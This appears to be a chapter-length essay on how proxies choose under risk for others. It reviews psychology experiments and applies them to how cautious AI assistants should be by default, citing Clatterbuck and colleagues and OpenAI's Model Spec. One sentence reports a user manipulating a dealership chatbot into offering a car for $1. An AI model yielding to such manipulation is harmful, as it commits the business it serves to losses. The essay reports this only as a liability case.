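Buchak's case for the cautious default rests partly on the claim that people ordinarily play safe when choosing for a stranger, and criticize anyone who doesn't. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people choose for others, but far fewer on which choices they criticize. Typically, participants choose between a safe and a risky option for themselves, and then they or another group choose between the same options for someone else.

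### Three reviews with three different averages

Atanasov's review, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted, pooled 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. People chose more cautiously for others than for themselves, with d = 0.15 (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation). If choices follow a bell curve, the average person choosing for someone else was more cautious than about 56% of people choosing for themselves, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Where losses were possible, d rose to 0.33, or about 63%. Where people could only gain, d was −0.06, too close to zero to count as a difference.

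Later reviews found no general shift towards caution. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) covers experiments of which some found more risk-taking for others, some found less and some found no change. Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) gives Polman and Wu's average effect as d = 0.10, towards risk. But in hypothetical scenarios with high stakes, Polman and Wu found much larger effects towards caution, from −0.66 to −0.78.

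Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found that the average difference between the risk people took for others and for themselves was almost exactly zero. In the next table, a positive number means that people took more risk for others.

| Kind of decision | Number of effects | Average difference |
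|---|---|---|
| Money | 54 | +0.01 |
| Medicine | 15 | −0.27 |
| Relationships | 9 | +0.55 |

The overall average is close to zero because the medical and relationship results nearly cancel out, so the average depends on which kinds of decision researchers happened to study. If each kind counted equally, it would be about +0.10. Without the relationship studies, and counting each remaining effect once, it would be about −0.05. This is probably the main reason the reviews disagree, since Atanasov included only studies from before 2012.

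The two reviews agree more about particular kinds of decision. Both found that people were more cautious for others in medicine and when facing losses. In Atanasov's review, the mere possibility of a loss was also associated with more caution, but Batteux and colleagues found no difference in financial choices that offered a gain but could end in a loss. This disagreement matters for financial advisers because most investments are of that kind.

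### Illness and the risk of death

In *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People* (2019), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney asked 86 students to imagine six illnesses, three serious (paraplegia, loss of speech and a vegetative state) and three milder (angina, headache and nausea). For each, the students could leave the illness untreated or choose a treatment that would either cure it completely or kill the patient. The chance of a cure started at 100% and fell in steps until they refused the treatment. They did this once for themselves and once for an unknown student of similar age.

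For the serious illnesses, students in the control group accepted treatment for themselves until the chance of a cure fell to about 55%. For the stranger, they stopped at about 67%. To compare this with Buchak's default, we can give death a value of 0 and full health a value of 1. A person then accepts treatment when r(p) is greater than the value of living with the illness. If the students were risk-neutral for themselves, that value was 0.55, and they chose for the stranger roughly as if r(p) = p^1.5. The function p^2.585, which fits the five-to-one limit, would have required a 79% chance of a cure. The students' cutoff for the stranger was therefore about halfway between the risk-neutral cutoff and the default's.

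The calculation assumes that the students thought the illness would be as bad for a stranger as for themselves. They may instead have thought that a stranger could live with paraplegia more easily than they could, and the experiment can't distinguish this difference in utilities from a difference in attitude to risk. Their answers for the milder illnesses also make it doubtful that they would choose this way in real life. On average they would have accepted a 24% chance of death to be rid of angina, a headache or nausea. As Batteux and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure may have encouraged such answers, because the treatment began as a certain cure and students had to decide when to abandon it.

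Batteux and colleagues suggest that people may be trying to keep others alive rather than to avoid risk in general. Another of their experiments helps to test this, because the gamble in it was the only way to survive. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (2019), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney recruited 153 people aged 18 to 80 who were in relationships. Each imagined an illness that would be fatal without a burdensome treatment. If the treatment worked, the patient would return to his present health. If it failed, he would survive but be bedbound or permanently unaware. Participants chose for themselves, chose for their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

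The participants accepted treatment for their partner at chances of success about 7 percentage points lower than for themselves. This is the bolder choice in Buchak's sense, because refusing leads to certain death, while accepting leads to either good health or severe disability. Anyone who refuses when the odds are poor presumably thinks the disability is worse than death. Suppose it is as much worse than death as good health is better than death. A risk-neutral proxy would then accept treatment when the chance of success was above 50%, and a proxy following the default would need about 76%. By accepting lower chances for their partner, the participants moved in the opposite direction from the default.

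This result weakens the support that the medical evidence gives Buchak. In most medical experiments, the safe option also makes death less likely, so a wish to keep the patient alive would lead to the same choices as risk avoidance. Participants may also have been thinking of themselves. They feared their partner's death more than their own, and people who have made such decisions in real life report struggling to set aside their wish not to lose the patient.

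### Sick passengers and invitations to dance

Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, studied more ordinary dangers. They gave 270 students eight scenarios about physical safety, such as whether to keep an aeroplane seat next to a passenger with flu and whether to ride with a drunk taxi driver. Another four were about romance, such as whether to ask an attractive person to dance. One group chose for themselves. A second named a friend with similar values and chose for that friend, and a third predicted what such a friend would choose. The table gives the share of risky choices.

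| | For themselves | For a friend | Prediction of the friend's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 30.5% | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| Relationships | 54.9% | 77.2% | 53.1% |

About half of the students would have stayed next to the sick passenger themselves, but only 16% would have left a friend there. By contrast, 58% would have asked the attractive person to dance, and 91% would have had a friend do it.

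Students' predictions about their friends bear on Buchak's rule of deferring to known attitudes to risk. Students expected their friends to take about as many risks as they would themselves, but chose differently for them. In a second experiment, 312 students considered bird flu, a radioactive bomb and hand-washing during flu season. Those who chose for a friend picked safer options than they did for themselves, while those who predicted a friend's choices expected the friend to take more risk than they would themselves.

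Predictions may still influence choices. In both experiments with students, different students made the predictions and the choices for a friend, so the results can't show whether someone who expects a friend to be bold also chooses more boldly for him. In the experiment with couples, everyone did both. Their predictions and choices were closely related (a correlation of 0.86), and remained so after allowing for what participants wanted for themselves. But participants accepted treatment for their partner at chances about 5 points lower than they predicted the partner would. Perhaps they started with what the partner would want and then adjusted it in favour of survival.

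### Large sums and professional choosers

Medical choices are usually more serious than choices about money in a laboratory, where participants often play for a few pounds. People might become more cautious with other people's money if the sums were larger. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney tested this in *Do we become more cautious for others …?*, with experiments on 120 and 276 people. In the first, half of the participants imagined sums between £50,000 and £1 million. Each choice was between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with the same average result, for example £50,000 for certain or a 20% chance of £250,000.

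A proxy who followed Buchak's default would never take such a gamble, because any risk-avoidant person prefers the certain amount. Participants in the first experiment gambled 29% of the time for themselves and 34% of the time for a stranger. The difference came from gains, since participants treated losses much the same for themselves and the stranger. The second experiment used sums of up to £50 and paid bonuses that depended on some of the choices. Participants again took more risk for others with gains. In the combined results, they also took more risk for others with large sums but not with small ones.

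Most of this research used students or members of the public, who may not choose as professionals do. Mayiwar tested 1,337 people in Norway, including 271 financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in local government and leaders at a hospital. The advisers chose between a safe and a risky pension investment, for themselves or for a client. The other groups decided about layoffs or salary negotiations, for themselves or a colleague.

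Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. In every group, people took more risk when the problem described the same outcomes as losses rather than gains, so the wording influenced the advisers more than whose pension it was. The professional groups were large enough to reliably reveal a difference of about 0.36 to 0.39, but not one as small as Atanasov's 0.15. A shift as large as the one Polman and Wu found in high-stakes scenarios would very probably have shown up. These choices were hypothetical too, and an adviser who risks a real complaint from a client may behave differently.

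### Why people choose differently for others

One explanation is that fear and excitement partly determine how people respond to risk, and a proxy who won't live with the result feels less of either. The proxy may also underestimate what the other person would feel, which psychologists call an empathy gap. Most people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so a calmer proxy should be closer to risk neutrality, gambling more over gains and less over losses. Financial experiments roughly fit this pattern. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney found in *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (2017) that people made choices closer to risk neutrality for a stranger than for themselves or a friend.

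Hsee and Weber, in *A fundamental prediction error*, found that people expected others to be more willing to take risks than they were themselves, even when they were paid for accurate predictions. The difference disappeared when the other person was vivid rather than abstract. An adviser who knows her client only from answers on a form might therefore overestimate how willing he is to take risks.

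Weaker feelings don't easily explain why students put their friends in less physical danger than themselves. In one safety scenario, the choice was whether to hang a shelf that was too heavy and might fall. If fear mainly restrains people when they are in danger themselves, students should have been more willing to let a friend hang the shelf than to hang it themselves, but they were less willing.

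Another possible explanation is responsibility. People may expect more blame for a loss they caused than credit for a gain, as Atanasov proposed, or they may share the reluctance of Bovens's proxy to let a disaster happen while she is in charge. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which people took more risk for others than for themselves until the experimenters made them accountable. The three psychologists tested this explanation with the six illnesses by telling some students to consider the patient's family and others that they would be legally responsible for a death they couldn't justify. For serious illnesses, the gap between choices for oneself and for a stranger was 17 points with the message about family, 15 with the legal message and 12 with neither, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

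Fear of blame does not always favour the safe option. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people who fear blame will choose certain gains for others but avoid certain losses, because a proxy who accepts a certain loss will have a loss to answer for, while one who gambles might not. An empathy gap predicts the opposite pattern.

Responsibility can also change behaviour when there is no gamble. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, asked people which of two circles contained more dots. A correct answer earned points for the participant alone or for everyone in a group of four. When the group depended on them, participants were just as accurate but less confident, even after the researchers showed them that they did equally well in both conditions. They also handed more decisions to experts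 who were right 90% of the time. Quadrupling the points for a participant who played alone did not reduce confidence, so the larger total reward doesn't explain the effect. Some proxies may therefore choose cautiously because they trust their judgement less. But these participants shared in the reward, whereas a doctor or adviser usually doesn't.

Stone and colleagues favour an explanation based on social norms. When people choose for themselves, they consider many things, including how much trouble the safe option would be, but when they choose for others, they mostly do what people around them approve of. Before the main experiment, they asked 309 other students which option they would take, which one their ideal self would take, and how far their friends would approve of each. Students said their ideal selves would take fewer physical risks than they would (30% instead of 43%) and more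 romantic ones (63% instead of 34%). The approval they expected from friends followed the same pattern.

This theory explains why the shift changes direction, which is harder to explain by weaker feelings or a general fear of blame. In the main experiment, the difference between choices for oneself and for a friend also tended to be larger in scenarios with stronger norms. But there were only twelve scenarios, and Stone and colleagues had selected ones with clear norms. The theory's prediction is also unclear for choices such as a pension, where it isn't obvious whether people approve more of growth or of safety.

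### From behaviour to a moral rule

The experiments support Buchak's description of ordinary practice for physical dangers and, with some qualification, for medicine, but not in general. People take more risk for others than for themselves in romance and sometimes with money. In earlier work that Stone and colleagues describe, people also thought it more inappropriate to choose a timid romantic option for someone else than for oneself. On Buchak's account, a proxy shouldn't attract more criticism for caution that stays within reason.

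Buchak could reply that a refusal on the dance floor matters so little that no reasonable person would let the risk of one stop them from asking. The default would then favour asking, and the students who wouldn't ask for themselves would be too shy by their own standards. This explanation is plausible, since so many of them wished they were bolder, but it suggests a different rule from Buchak's, in which people choose for others as they wish they could choose for themselves. Makins similarly proposes that doctors should follow the attitude to risk that a patient endorses, but the students used their own ideals instead of asking what their friends endorsed.

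There is also a problem with inferring how proxies should choose from how people do choose. If the students' caution about physical danger were evidence that proxies should be cautious, their willingness to depart from what friends would probably choose would be evidence that proxies needn't defer to the other person's likely preferences. Buchak accepts the first conclusion but rejects the second. People's own standards seem closer to Buchak's view than their choices do. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people who had decided for dying relatives said they considered the patient's wishes, but that these sometimes conflicted with their own values or the family's well-being. In the experiment with couples, participants who were more confident that they had chosen rightly for their partner were less likely to accept extra treatment for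 him.

Why proxies are cautious also matters for the moral question. If they are cautious only because they fear blame, their caution may benefit the proxies more than the people they choose for, as it did when employers put workers' pensions in cash. Buchak could answer that this fear reflects complaints people do make, but experiments can record those complaints without showing which are justified.

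In a closer test of Buchak's description, participants would judge proxies instead of acting as proxies. An experimenter could fix how good each outcome is for the other person, state the odds, and vary only whether the proxy knows that person's attitude to risk. Participants would say how much they blame a proxy whose caution made the person miss a gain, and how much they blame one whose boldness caused an equal loss. If they blamed both equally when the person's attitude was unknown, Buchak could no longer claim that people already accept the asymmetry. If they blamed only the bold proxy, a critic could still argue that the blame was unfair.

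## An AI assistant acting for one user

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use a choice between two restaurants to show that an AI assistant, like a human proxy, needs to know its user's attitude to risk as well as the user's preferences and the odds. Restaurant A is new and popular but doesn't take reservations, while restaurant B is mediocre but takes them. Nate and Kate both value dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B, and both put their chance of getting into A at about 50%. Nate tries A, but Kate books a table at B.

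Suppose dinner at A is worth 10, dinner at B is worth 4, and going home hungry is worth 0. Trying A is worth 10 × r(0.5), which is 5 for Nate if he is risk-neutral and 2.5 for Kate if her r(p) = p². An assistant that followed Buchak's default would value trying A at about 1.7 and book B for any new user. It would try A at even odds only if dinner there were worth more than six times as much as dinner at B. That seems far too cautious for choosing a restaurant, but the same assistant may also book flights, send emails and invest money.

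### Copying the user or giving her a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk, so Kate's would book B and Nate's would try A. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or offers a few versions to choose from. Both are proxies in the wider sense that they choose for someone else, but only the proxy agent follows Thoma's deferential view, while the off-the-shelf tool follows the permissive or the required view.

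The right design depends partly on the assistant's role. Lawyers and personal assistants speak for their clients, while doctors and travel agents usually don't. If an AI assistant writes to people in Kate's name, perhaps without telling them that it is an AI, it misrepresents her whenever it takes chances that she wouldn't take. This is a good argument for copying her attitude to risk in emails, but a weak one for copying it in restaurant bookings, since nobody learns anything about her from those.

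For bookings, more depends on Thoma's question of whether the user values safety for its own sake. In another example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, Pat gets to the airport three hours before her flight and Matt only one hour before his, although they hate waiting equally and hate missing flights equally. If Pat can't bear the stress of having little time to spare, an assistant that allows her one hour harms her even when she catches the plane. If she arrives early only to avoid missing the plane, and she catches it, the assistant has saved her two hours.

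Many designs lie between the two. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven, from the least developer control to the most:

| Design | Who sets the attitude to risk |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | The user |
| Deference with guardrails | The user, unless her attitude is unreasonable |
| Partly adjustable default | The developer at first, with some movement towards the user |
| Demographic calibration | People who resemble the user |
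| Menu of assistants | The user, from a few attitudes that the developer offers |
| Different settings for different domains | The developer, with more caution where more is at stake |
| One fixed setting | The developer |

The Risk Principle resembles the second design when the assistant knows the user's attitude to risk and the last when it doesn't. Guardrails can matter even for cautious users. If a user is very anxious about being late, her self-driving car might speed to give her the best chance of arriving on time. Her caution about lateness would then lead the car to risk a crash, which is worse.

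Investors already choose from a similar menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that compares three portfolios, with 30%, 60% and 80% of the money in shares. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000, $676,000 and $892,000 respectively, with largest losses of 14%, 32% and 44%. An ordinary investor can understand that choice without knowing what a risk function is. A developer could similarly publish how many flights each version of a travel assistant missed and how long its users spent in airports. Such a record would be harder to produce for an assistant fitted to Kate alone, because nobody else would have used it.

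### Should developers make assistants cautious by default?

Whichever design a developer chooses, some users will get an assistant whose attitude to risk does not match their own. The developer may know nothing about a new user, may sell one assistant to everyone, or may offer too few options to suit each person exactly. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore ask whether it is worse for an assistant to be too bold or too cautious.

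They compare the problem to choosing between two tests for tuberculosis. Kit A misses 10% of people who have the disease and gives a false alarm to 1% of those who don't. Kit B misses 1% and gives a false alarm to 10%. Neither kit is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have tuberculosis. Kit B finds nine more of them than Kit A but gives 81 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a case is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

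If only 10 people in the group had the disease, Kit B would find about one more of them and cause 89 more false alarms, so missing a case would have to be about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm to justify choosing Kit B. The comparison supports caution only when cautious users are common enough or when mistakes about them are bad enough. Buchak's rule is stricter, because under it a large majority of bold users doesn't outweigh a sizable cautious minority.

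Clatterbuck and colleagues support a cautious default by citing the common intuition that treating a bold person cautiously is better than treating a cautious person boldly. They also cite Buchak's carpool case, and think the default fits the usual understanding of a duty of care. A manufacturer, for example, must take reasonable precautions against harming its customers, and people usually understand harm as an injury or a loss.

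Their objection concerns missed gains. A client whose financial planner is more cautious than he is can complain that she made him less likely to get the high return he wanted. They read Buchak as assuming that losses matter more than missed gains, which already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion. They add that courts are more willing to compensate people for losses than for missed gains, and that some scholars explain this practice by risk aversion too. If so, the law does not independently support the default.

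Clatterbuck and colleagues write that Buchak gives no justification for the asymmetry, but they overlook the 2017 argument from complaints. However, that argument doesn't establish a limit as high as five to one, so their objection still applies to a limit that high.

Evidence about ordinary attitudes also suggests that five to one is a poor estimate for a new user. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people commonly give up between 20% and 50% of a gamble's expected value for certainty. For a coin toss between 0 and 10, someone who gives up 20% accepts 4 for certain, and so weights the worse half 1.5 times as much as the better half. Someone who gives up 50% weights it three times as much. Under Buchak's default of five to one, a person would give up 67%. A developer who wanted to match as many users as possible would make the assistant somewhat cautious, but much less so than the Risk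 Principle requires.

Clatterbuck and colleagues ultimately make the default depend on the developer's own attitude to risk. A cautious developer may give up the chance to create an assistant that does more for its users, to be sure that it doesn't cause them losses. This describes the decision well but doesn't justify it, because the developer is also choosing for people whose attitudes she doesn't know, and the default was supposed to settle whether she may use her own. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Bovens in support of giving developers' attitudes some weight, but Bovens's proxy has a conscience to protect, whereas a company may mainly be protecting itself from lawsuits.

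### Duties of care and liability

The modern law of negligence grew out of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a British case about a manufacturer's duty to its customers. The law requires people to take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can foresee would probably injure those closely affected. This duty is fairly clear for a manufacturer of bicycle helmets. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it is less clear for the developer of an AI assistant, because the assistant stands between the developer and the harm, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. If acting on an attitude to risk that Kate rejects is harmful in itself, the developer has a duty to match her attitude accurately. If only bad results are harmful, the developer's duty is to avoid exposing her to unreasonable danger.

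Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish negligence from recklessness by what the developer knows. A driver who has never had her brakes checked is negligent, and one who knows they are bad and drives anyway is reckless. Similarly, a developer would be negligent to release a travel assistant without testing how often it bought non-refundable tickets for people who then had to cancel. She would be reckless if she knew it did this often and took no precautions. Offering a menu transfers some responsibility to users, but Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that this excuses everything. They ask whether it would be responsible to offer a financial assistant so bold that it might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets.

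Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for what an AI system does. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a bereaved customer a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. By contrast, a Chevrolet dealership didn't have to honour its chatbot's offer of a car for $1, which a user had manipulated it into making. Neither case concerned an attitude to risk, but both suggest that a developer's liability may depend on what she could have foreseen and prevented.

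Liability could also make assistants more cautious than their users want. A user who loses $300 on an unused ticket knows exactly what the assistant cost him, but a user whose assistant always buys refundable tickets may never add up the extra he has paid. Fear of being sued led American employers to keep workers' pensions in cash, and developers have a similar incentive.

### Learning a user's attitude

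A developer who wants a proxy agent has to find out how much risk each user accepts. Clatterbuck and colleagues connect three kinds of evidence with three ways of training or instructing an AI system. In imitation learning, the system copies what the user has done. In prompting, the user describes her attitude in words, such as "be risk averse". In preference modelling, she compares options, such as a series of lotteries, and the system infers the rule behind her answers.

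Lotteries look like the most exact of these methods. In a well-known version by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people make ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery. The safe one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize starts at 10% and rises by 10 points with each choice. A risk-neutral person picks the safe lottery four times and then switches. Across several versions, Holt and Laury classed 56–81% of participants as risk-averse, 13–29% as risk-neutral and 6–15% as risk-loving.

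An assistant can infer a range for someone's risk function from the point at which she switches. If these small sums are worth their face value and r(p) = pᵏ, the risky lottery is better once r(p) is above about 0.45. Kate, whose k is 2, should switch at the seventh choice. The assistant could then infer that her k is between about 1.6 and 2.3, which means she gives the worse half of the outcomes between two and four times as much weight as the better half. If she hesitated and switched one choice later, it would infer a k between 2.3 and 3.6 and a weight between four and eleven times as great. It would then try restaurant A for her only if the chance of a table were above some figure between 67% and 78%, although her own threshold is 63%.

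Clatterbuck and colleagues find that such errors are more than occasional. The estimates change with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and the context, and different methods give inconsistent results for the same person. Hypothetical choices also predict real ones poorly. One reason may be that people don't have a single stable risk function. Many buy both insurance and lottery tickets, for example, which is hard to explain by a single attitude to risk. A system that fitted Kate's answers closely might therefore learn the peculiarities of the questionnaire and still book the wrong restaurant.

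They consider actual behaviour a more valid sign of someone's attitude to risk than hypothetical choices. They also think that people's general descriptions of themselves, and their reports of risks they have taken, are less precise than preferences among lotteries but steadier and more reliable.

This partly conflicts with Buchak's advice to ask HIV volunteers about hypothetical trade-offs. Past behaviour is harder to interpret than answers to such questions. Kate may have always bought refundable tickets only because her employer paid for them, for example. But her answer to a hypothetical question is of little use if it doesn't predict what she wants when the choice is real, even if the question isolates her attitude to risk perfectly. An assistant could look at what she did and then ask her why.

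Because the best evidence is coarse, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest sorting users into a few classes by their general attitude to risk. The classes might be enough, or the assistant might start with them and learn more. The restaurant example shows why this needn't leave users much worse off. Suppose the classes are k = 1 and k = 2, and the assistant puts a user whose k is 1.5 in the more cautious class. He would try A if the chance of a table was above 54%, but the assistant would do so only above 63%. It would make the wrong booking only if the chance was between those figures, and in that range he doesn't much mind which restaurant he gets.

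Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest that an assistant ask for feedback when something goes wrong. It could tell the user that a bad result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that. This is better than asking her to rate the result, since a good decision can turn out badly. But if the assistant asks only after bad results, she may be annoyed when she answers, and it may learn to be more cautious than she would want on reflection.

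### The attitudes that models already have

A language model may already tend towards caution or boldness before anyone tries to match it to a user. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how risky a model judges a situation to be from what it then chooses. A model that turns down a gamble may have overestimated the danger, or may have judged it correctly and still preferred to avoid it. The study measures how strongly each model responds to the risk it perceives and how cautious or bold its choices are overall. Most models kept their position relative to the others across very different tasks, but the attitudes differed between model designs and generations.

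*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from repeated interactions in which models played against copies of themselves and against other models. The leading models had stable styles that ranged from conservative to aggressive. If these tendencies carry over to bookings and purchases, Kate's assistant could become bolder when its developer replaces the underlying model, even though nothing about Kate has changed.

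A proxy agent also has to predict what its user would choose, and models may do this badly. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared the choices of two models with those of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, using lottery tasks from a transport survey. Both models were more risk-averse than the people. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model long since overtaken by newer ones, matched people's choices more closely than the other model did. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the models' predictions in Chinese were further from people's answers than their predictions in English, so an assistant's estimate of how much risk its user would accept might depend on the language she uses.

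A stable tendency would matter less if the model reliably changed its behaviour when a user stated how much risk she would accept. One could test this in the restaurant example by varying the chance of a table and recording when the assistant stops booking B. It should switch at 40% for a user who wants it to be risk-neutral, and at about 70% for one who wants the worse half to count five times as much. A model might describe itself as more cautious after the second instruction but still switch at the same point. The instruction "be risk averse" is also imprecise, since any threshold above 40% would satisfy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that models tend to overgeneralize from instructions. For example, an assistant told to be cautious with a user's savings may also avoid new restaurants.

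Even an assistant with the right attitude to risk may behave differently when its resources are limited. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when they run out of resources. The need to keep going can make an agent bolder or more cautious than the person it acts for, who may not face the same limit. For example, a travel assistant that stops working once it has spent its monthly allowance might buy cheap non-refundable tickets to make the money last, even though its user would pay more to be able to cancel.

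### Choosing cautiously, asking or doing nothing

Developers also tell their models what to do when a user's wishes are unclear. OpenAI publishes its instructions in the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

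OpenAI's guidance on caution mostly concerns side effects, such as deleting a file or sending an email that the user didn't expect. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), a model should minimize irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and favour approaches it can undo, while balancing all this against getting the task done quickly and well.

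Favouring reversible options is a different kind of caution from Buchak's. A refundable ticket is both easier to reverse and less risky, but sometimes the more reversible option is the riskier one. A saver can sell shares on any working day, though their value may fall by a third before she does. An annuity that pays a fixed income for life is hard to undo, but it removes the risk of running out of money. A model that always favoured the reversible option would choose the shares, while one that followed Buchak's default might well choose the annuity.

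According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec also directs a model to seek clarification as needed or to offer safer alternatives. The model should check with the user if it thinks he might not endorse his request on reflection, or if a new opportunity has come up that he might want. The earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates the danger of guessing with the example of a user who asks a model to clean up his desktop and finds that it has deleted all his files.

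Inaction has a much smaller role. In the 2025 version, a model should default to it when two of OpenAI's highest-level rules conflict. This default covers conflicts between firm prohibitions, so it doesn't require a travel assistant to leave a flight unbooked because it is unsure what the user wants.

The new Spec is also relevant to Makins's suggestion that a proxy should follow the attitude to risk someone endorses on reflection. OpenAI wants a model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, and to help him reflect. But the model must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. If a man usually buys the cheapest ticket and often regrets it, his assistant may remind him of this, but it shouldn't buy him a refundable one against his instructions. This avoids the paternalism that Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby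 found in Makins's proposal.

It is less clear what the assistant may infer when the man has given no instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz notes that models should not overgeneralize from this evidence or let it override the details of a request. He adds that OpenAI has moved its principle on side effects from the highest level of authority down to the user level. A user can now override that principle, but only explicitly, whereas the user's habits or the context can be enough to override a guideline.

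This suggests a partial answer to Buchak's open question of how much a proxy must know before it may act on someone's willingness to take risks. Past purchases can help a model understand what a user wants, but it needs the user's express permission to set aside its caution about side effects. Models may not behave as the Spec requires. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

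### A refundable ticket or a cheaper one

Consider an assistant that has to book a flight for a new user. A non-refundable ticket costs $300 and a refundable one costs $400. There is a 15% chance that he will have to cancel, which he would regard as the worse outcome. Let V be what the trip is worth to him and q the chance that he travels. If every dollar counts equally, the two tickets are worth

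refundable: r(q)(V − 400)

non-refundable: −300 + r(q)V

The non-refundable ticket is therefore better by 400 × r(q) − 300. The value of the trip doesn't matter as long as it exceeds the fare.

| User | Risk function | Buy the non-refundable ticket if the chance of cancelling is below | Advantage of that ticket at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-inclined | √p | 44% | +$69 |
| Risk-neutral | p | 25% | +$40 |
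| Risk-avoidant | p² | 13% | −$11 |
| Default attitude, at five to one | p^2.585 | 11% | −$37 |

An assistant that followed the Risk Principle would buy the refundable ticket for him, but this choice depends on why he might cancel. Suppose he is flying to look after his sick mother and will cancel only if she recovers. He would then get the refund in the better outcome, while the cheaper ticket would save him $100 in the worse one. With the default attitude, he would want the non-refundable ticket unless the chance of cancelling was above 58%. An assistant that treated refundable tickets as the cautious choice would get this wrong, and it couldn't distinguish the two cases using only the prices and the odds.

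Asking him would settle the matter, but it has drawbacks. Suppose he is asleep, interrupting him in the morning would be as bad for him as losing $5, and there is a 30% chance that both fares will rise by $100 overnight. The next table returns to the case in which cancelling is the worse outcome, and compares each response with buying the refundable ticket and doing nothing further.

| What the assistant does | Worth to a risk-neutral user | Worth to a user with the default attitude |
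|---|---|---|
| Buys the non-refundable ticket now | +$40 | −$37 |
| Buys the refundable ticket now | $0 | $0 |
| Buys the refundable ticket now and asks in the morning | +$23 | −$5 |
| Asks first and buys in the morning | +$5 | −$45 |

Asking first is the worst response for a cautious user, even though it looks respectful, because the fare may rise while the assistant waits. If the assistant bought nothing and never asked, the user might lose the trip. It is much better to buy the refundable ticket and then ask. If the user is risk-neutral and the cheaper ticket is still available, the assistant can cancel the first ticket and buy the cheaper one. The main reason to make the cautious choice here is that it keeps both options open until the user answers, which is a better reason than an assumption about the user's character.

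Whether the assistant should ask depends on how many users would give a different answer and how much they would gain. Suppose every user is either risk-neutral or has the default attitude. Asking in the morning would then be worth the interruption on average if more than about 18% were risk-neutral. For tickets a tenth as expensive, even a risk-neutral user would gain less than $3 from being asked, so the assistant should buy the refundable one without asking. If it had to ask before every purchase, the interruptions would be worse for the user than the small mistakes they prevented.

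He could avoid most of these interruptions by giving a general answer once. A user who books twenty flights a year might tell his assistant to buy refundable tickets whenever his chance of cancelling is at least one in eight, and a single $5 interruption would then cost him 25 cents a flight. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes something similar for dots, the company's always-on agents, which work across the apps that a user connects. Users define what the agents may do on their own and can set Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before an agent acts.

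An assistant can also ask in a way that mainly protects its developer. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by making users approve a plan at the last second. They think approval is genuine only if the user has enough information about what the assistant is doing and why, and can attend to it. For the flight, the assistant should tell him that the $300 ticket is non-refundable, that he could pay $100 more for a refundable one, and how likely it seems that he'll need a refund, rather than just show a "confirm" button beside the fare.

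## One AI system making many choices for many users

A developer may sell the same travel assistant to a million people, so the attitude to risk she gives it affects a million bookings. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whose point of view should determine that attitude, and calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent may be a proxy for a low-level agent, such as its user or the human driver it replaces, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control how every copy behaves.

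The designer can consider one choice at a time, as the user would face it (the low-level view), or add up the expected results of all the choices that all the copies will make (the high-level view). Thoma argues that the two views can give different answers when the choices involve risk, even if the choices don't affect each other. One might otherwise expect the views to agree, since whatever is right in one case should be right in a hundred similar ones.

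### From one rescue to a hundred

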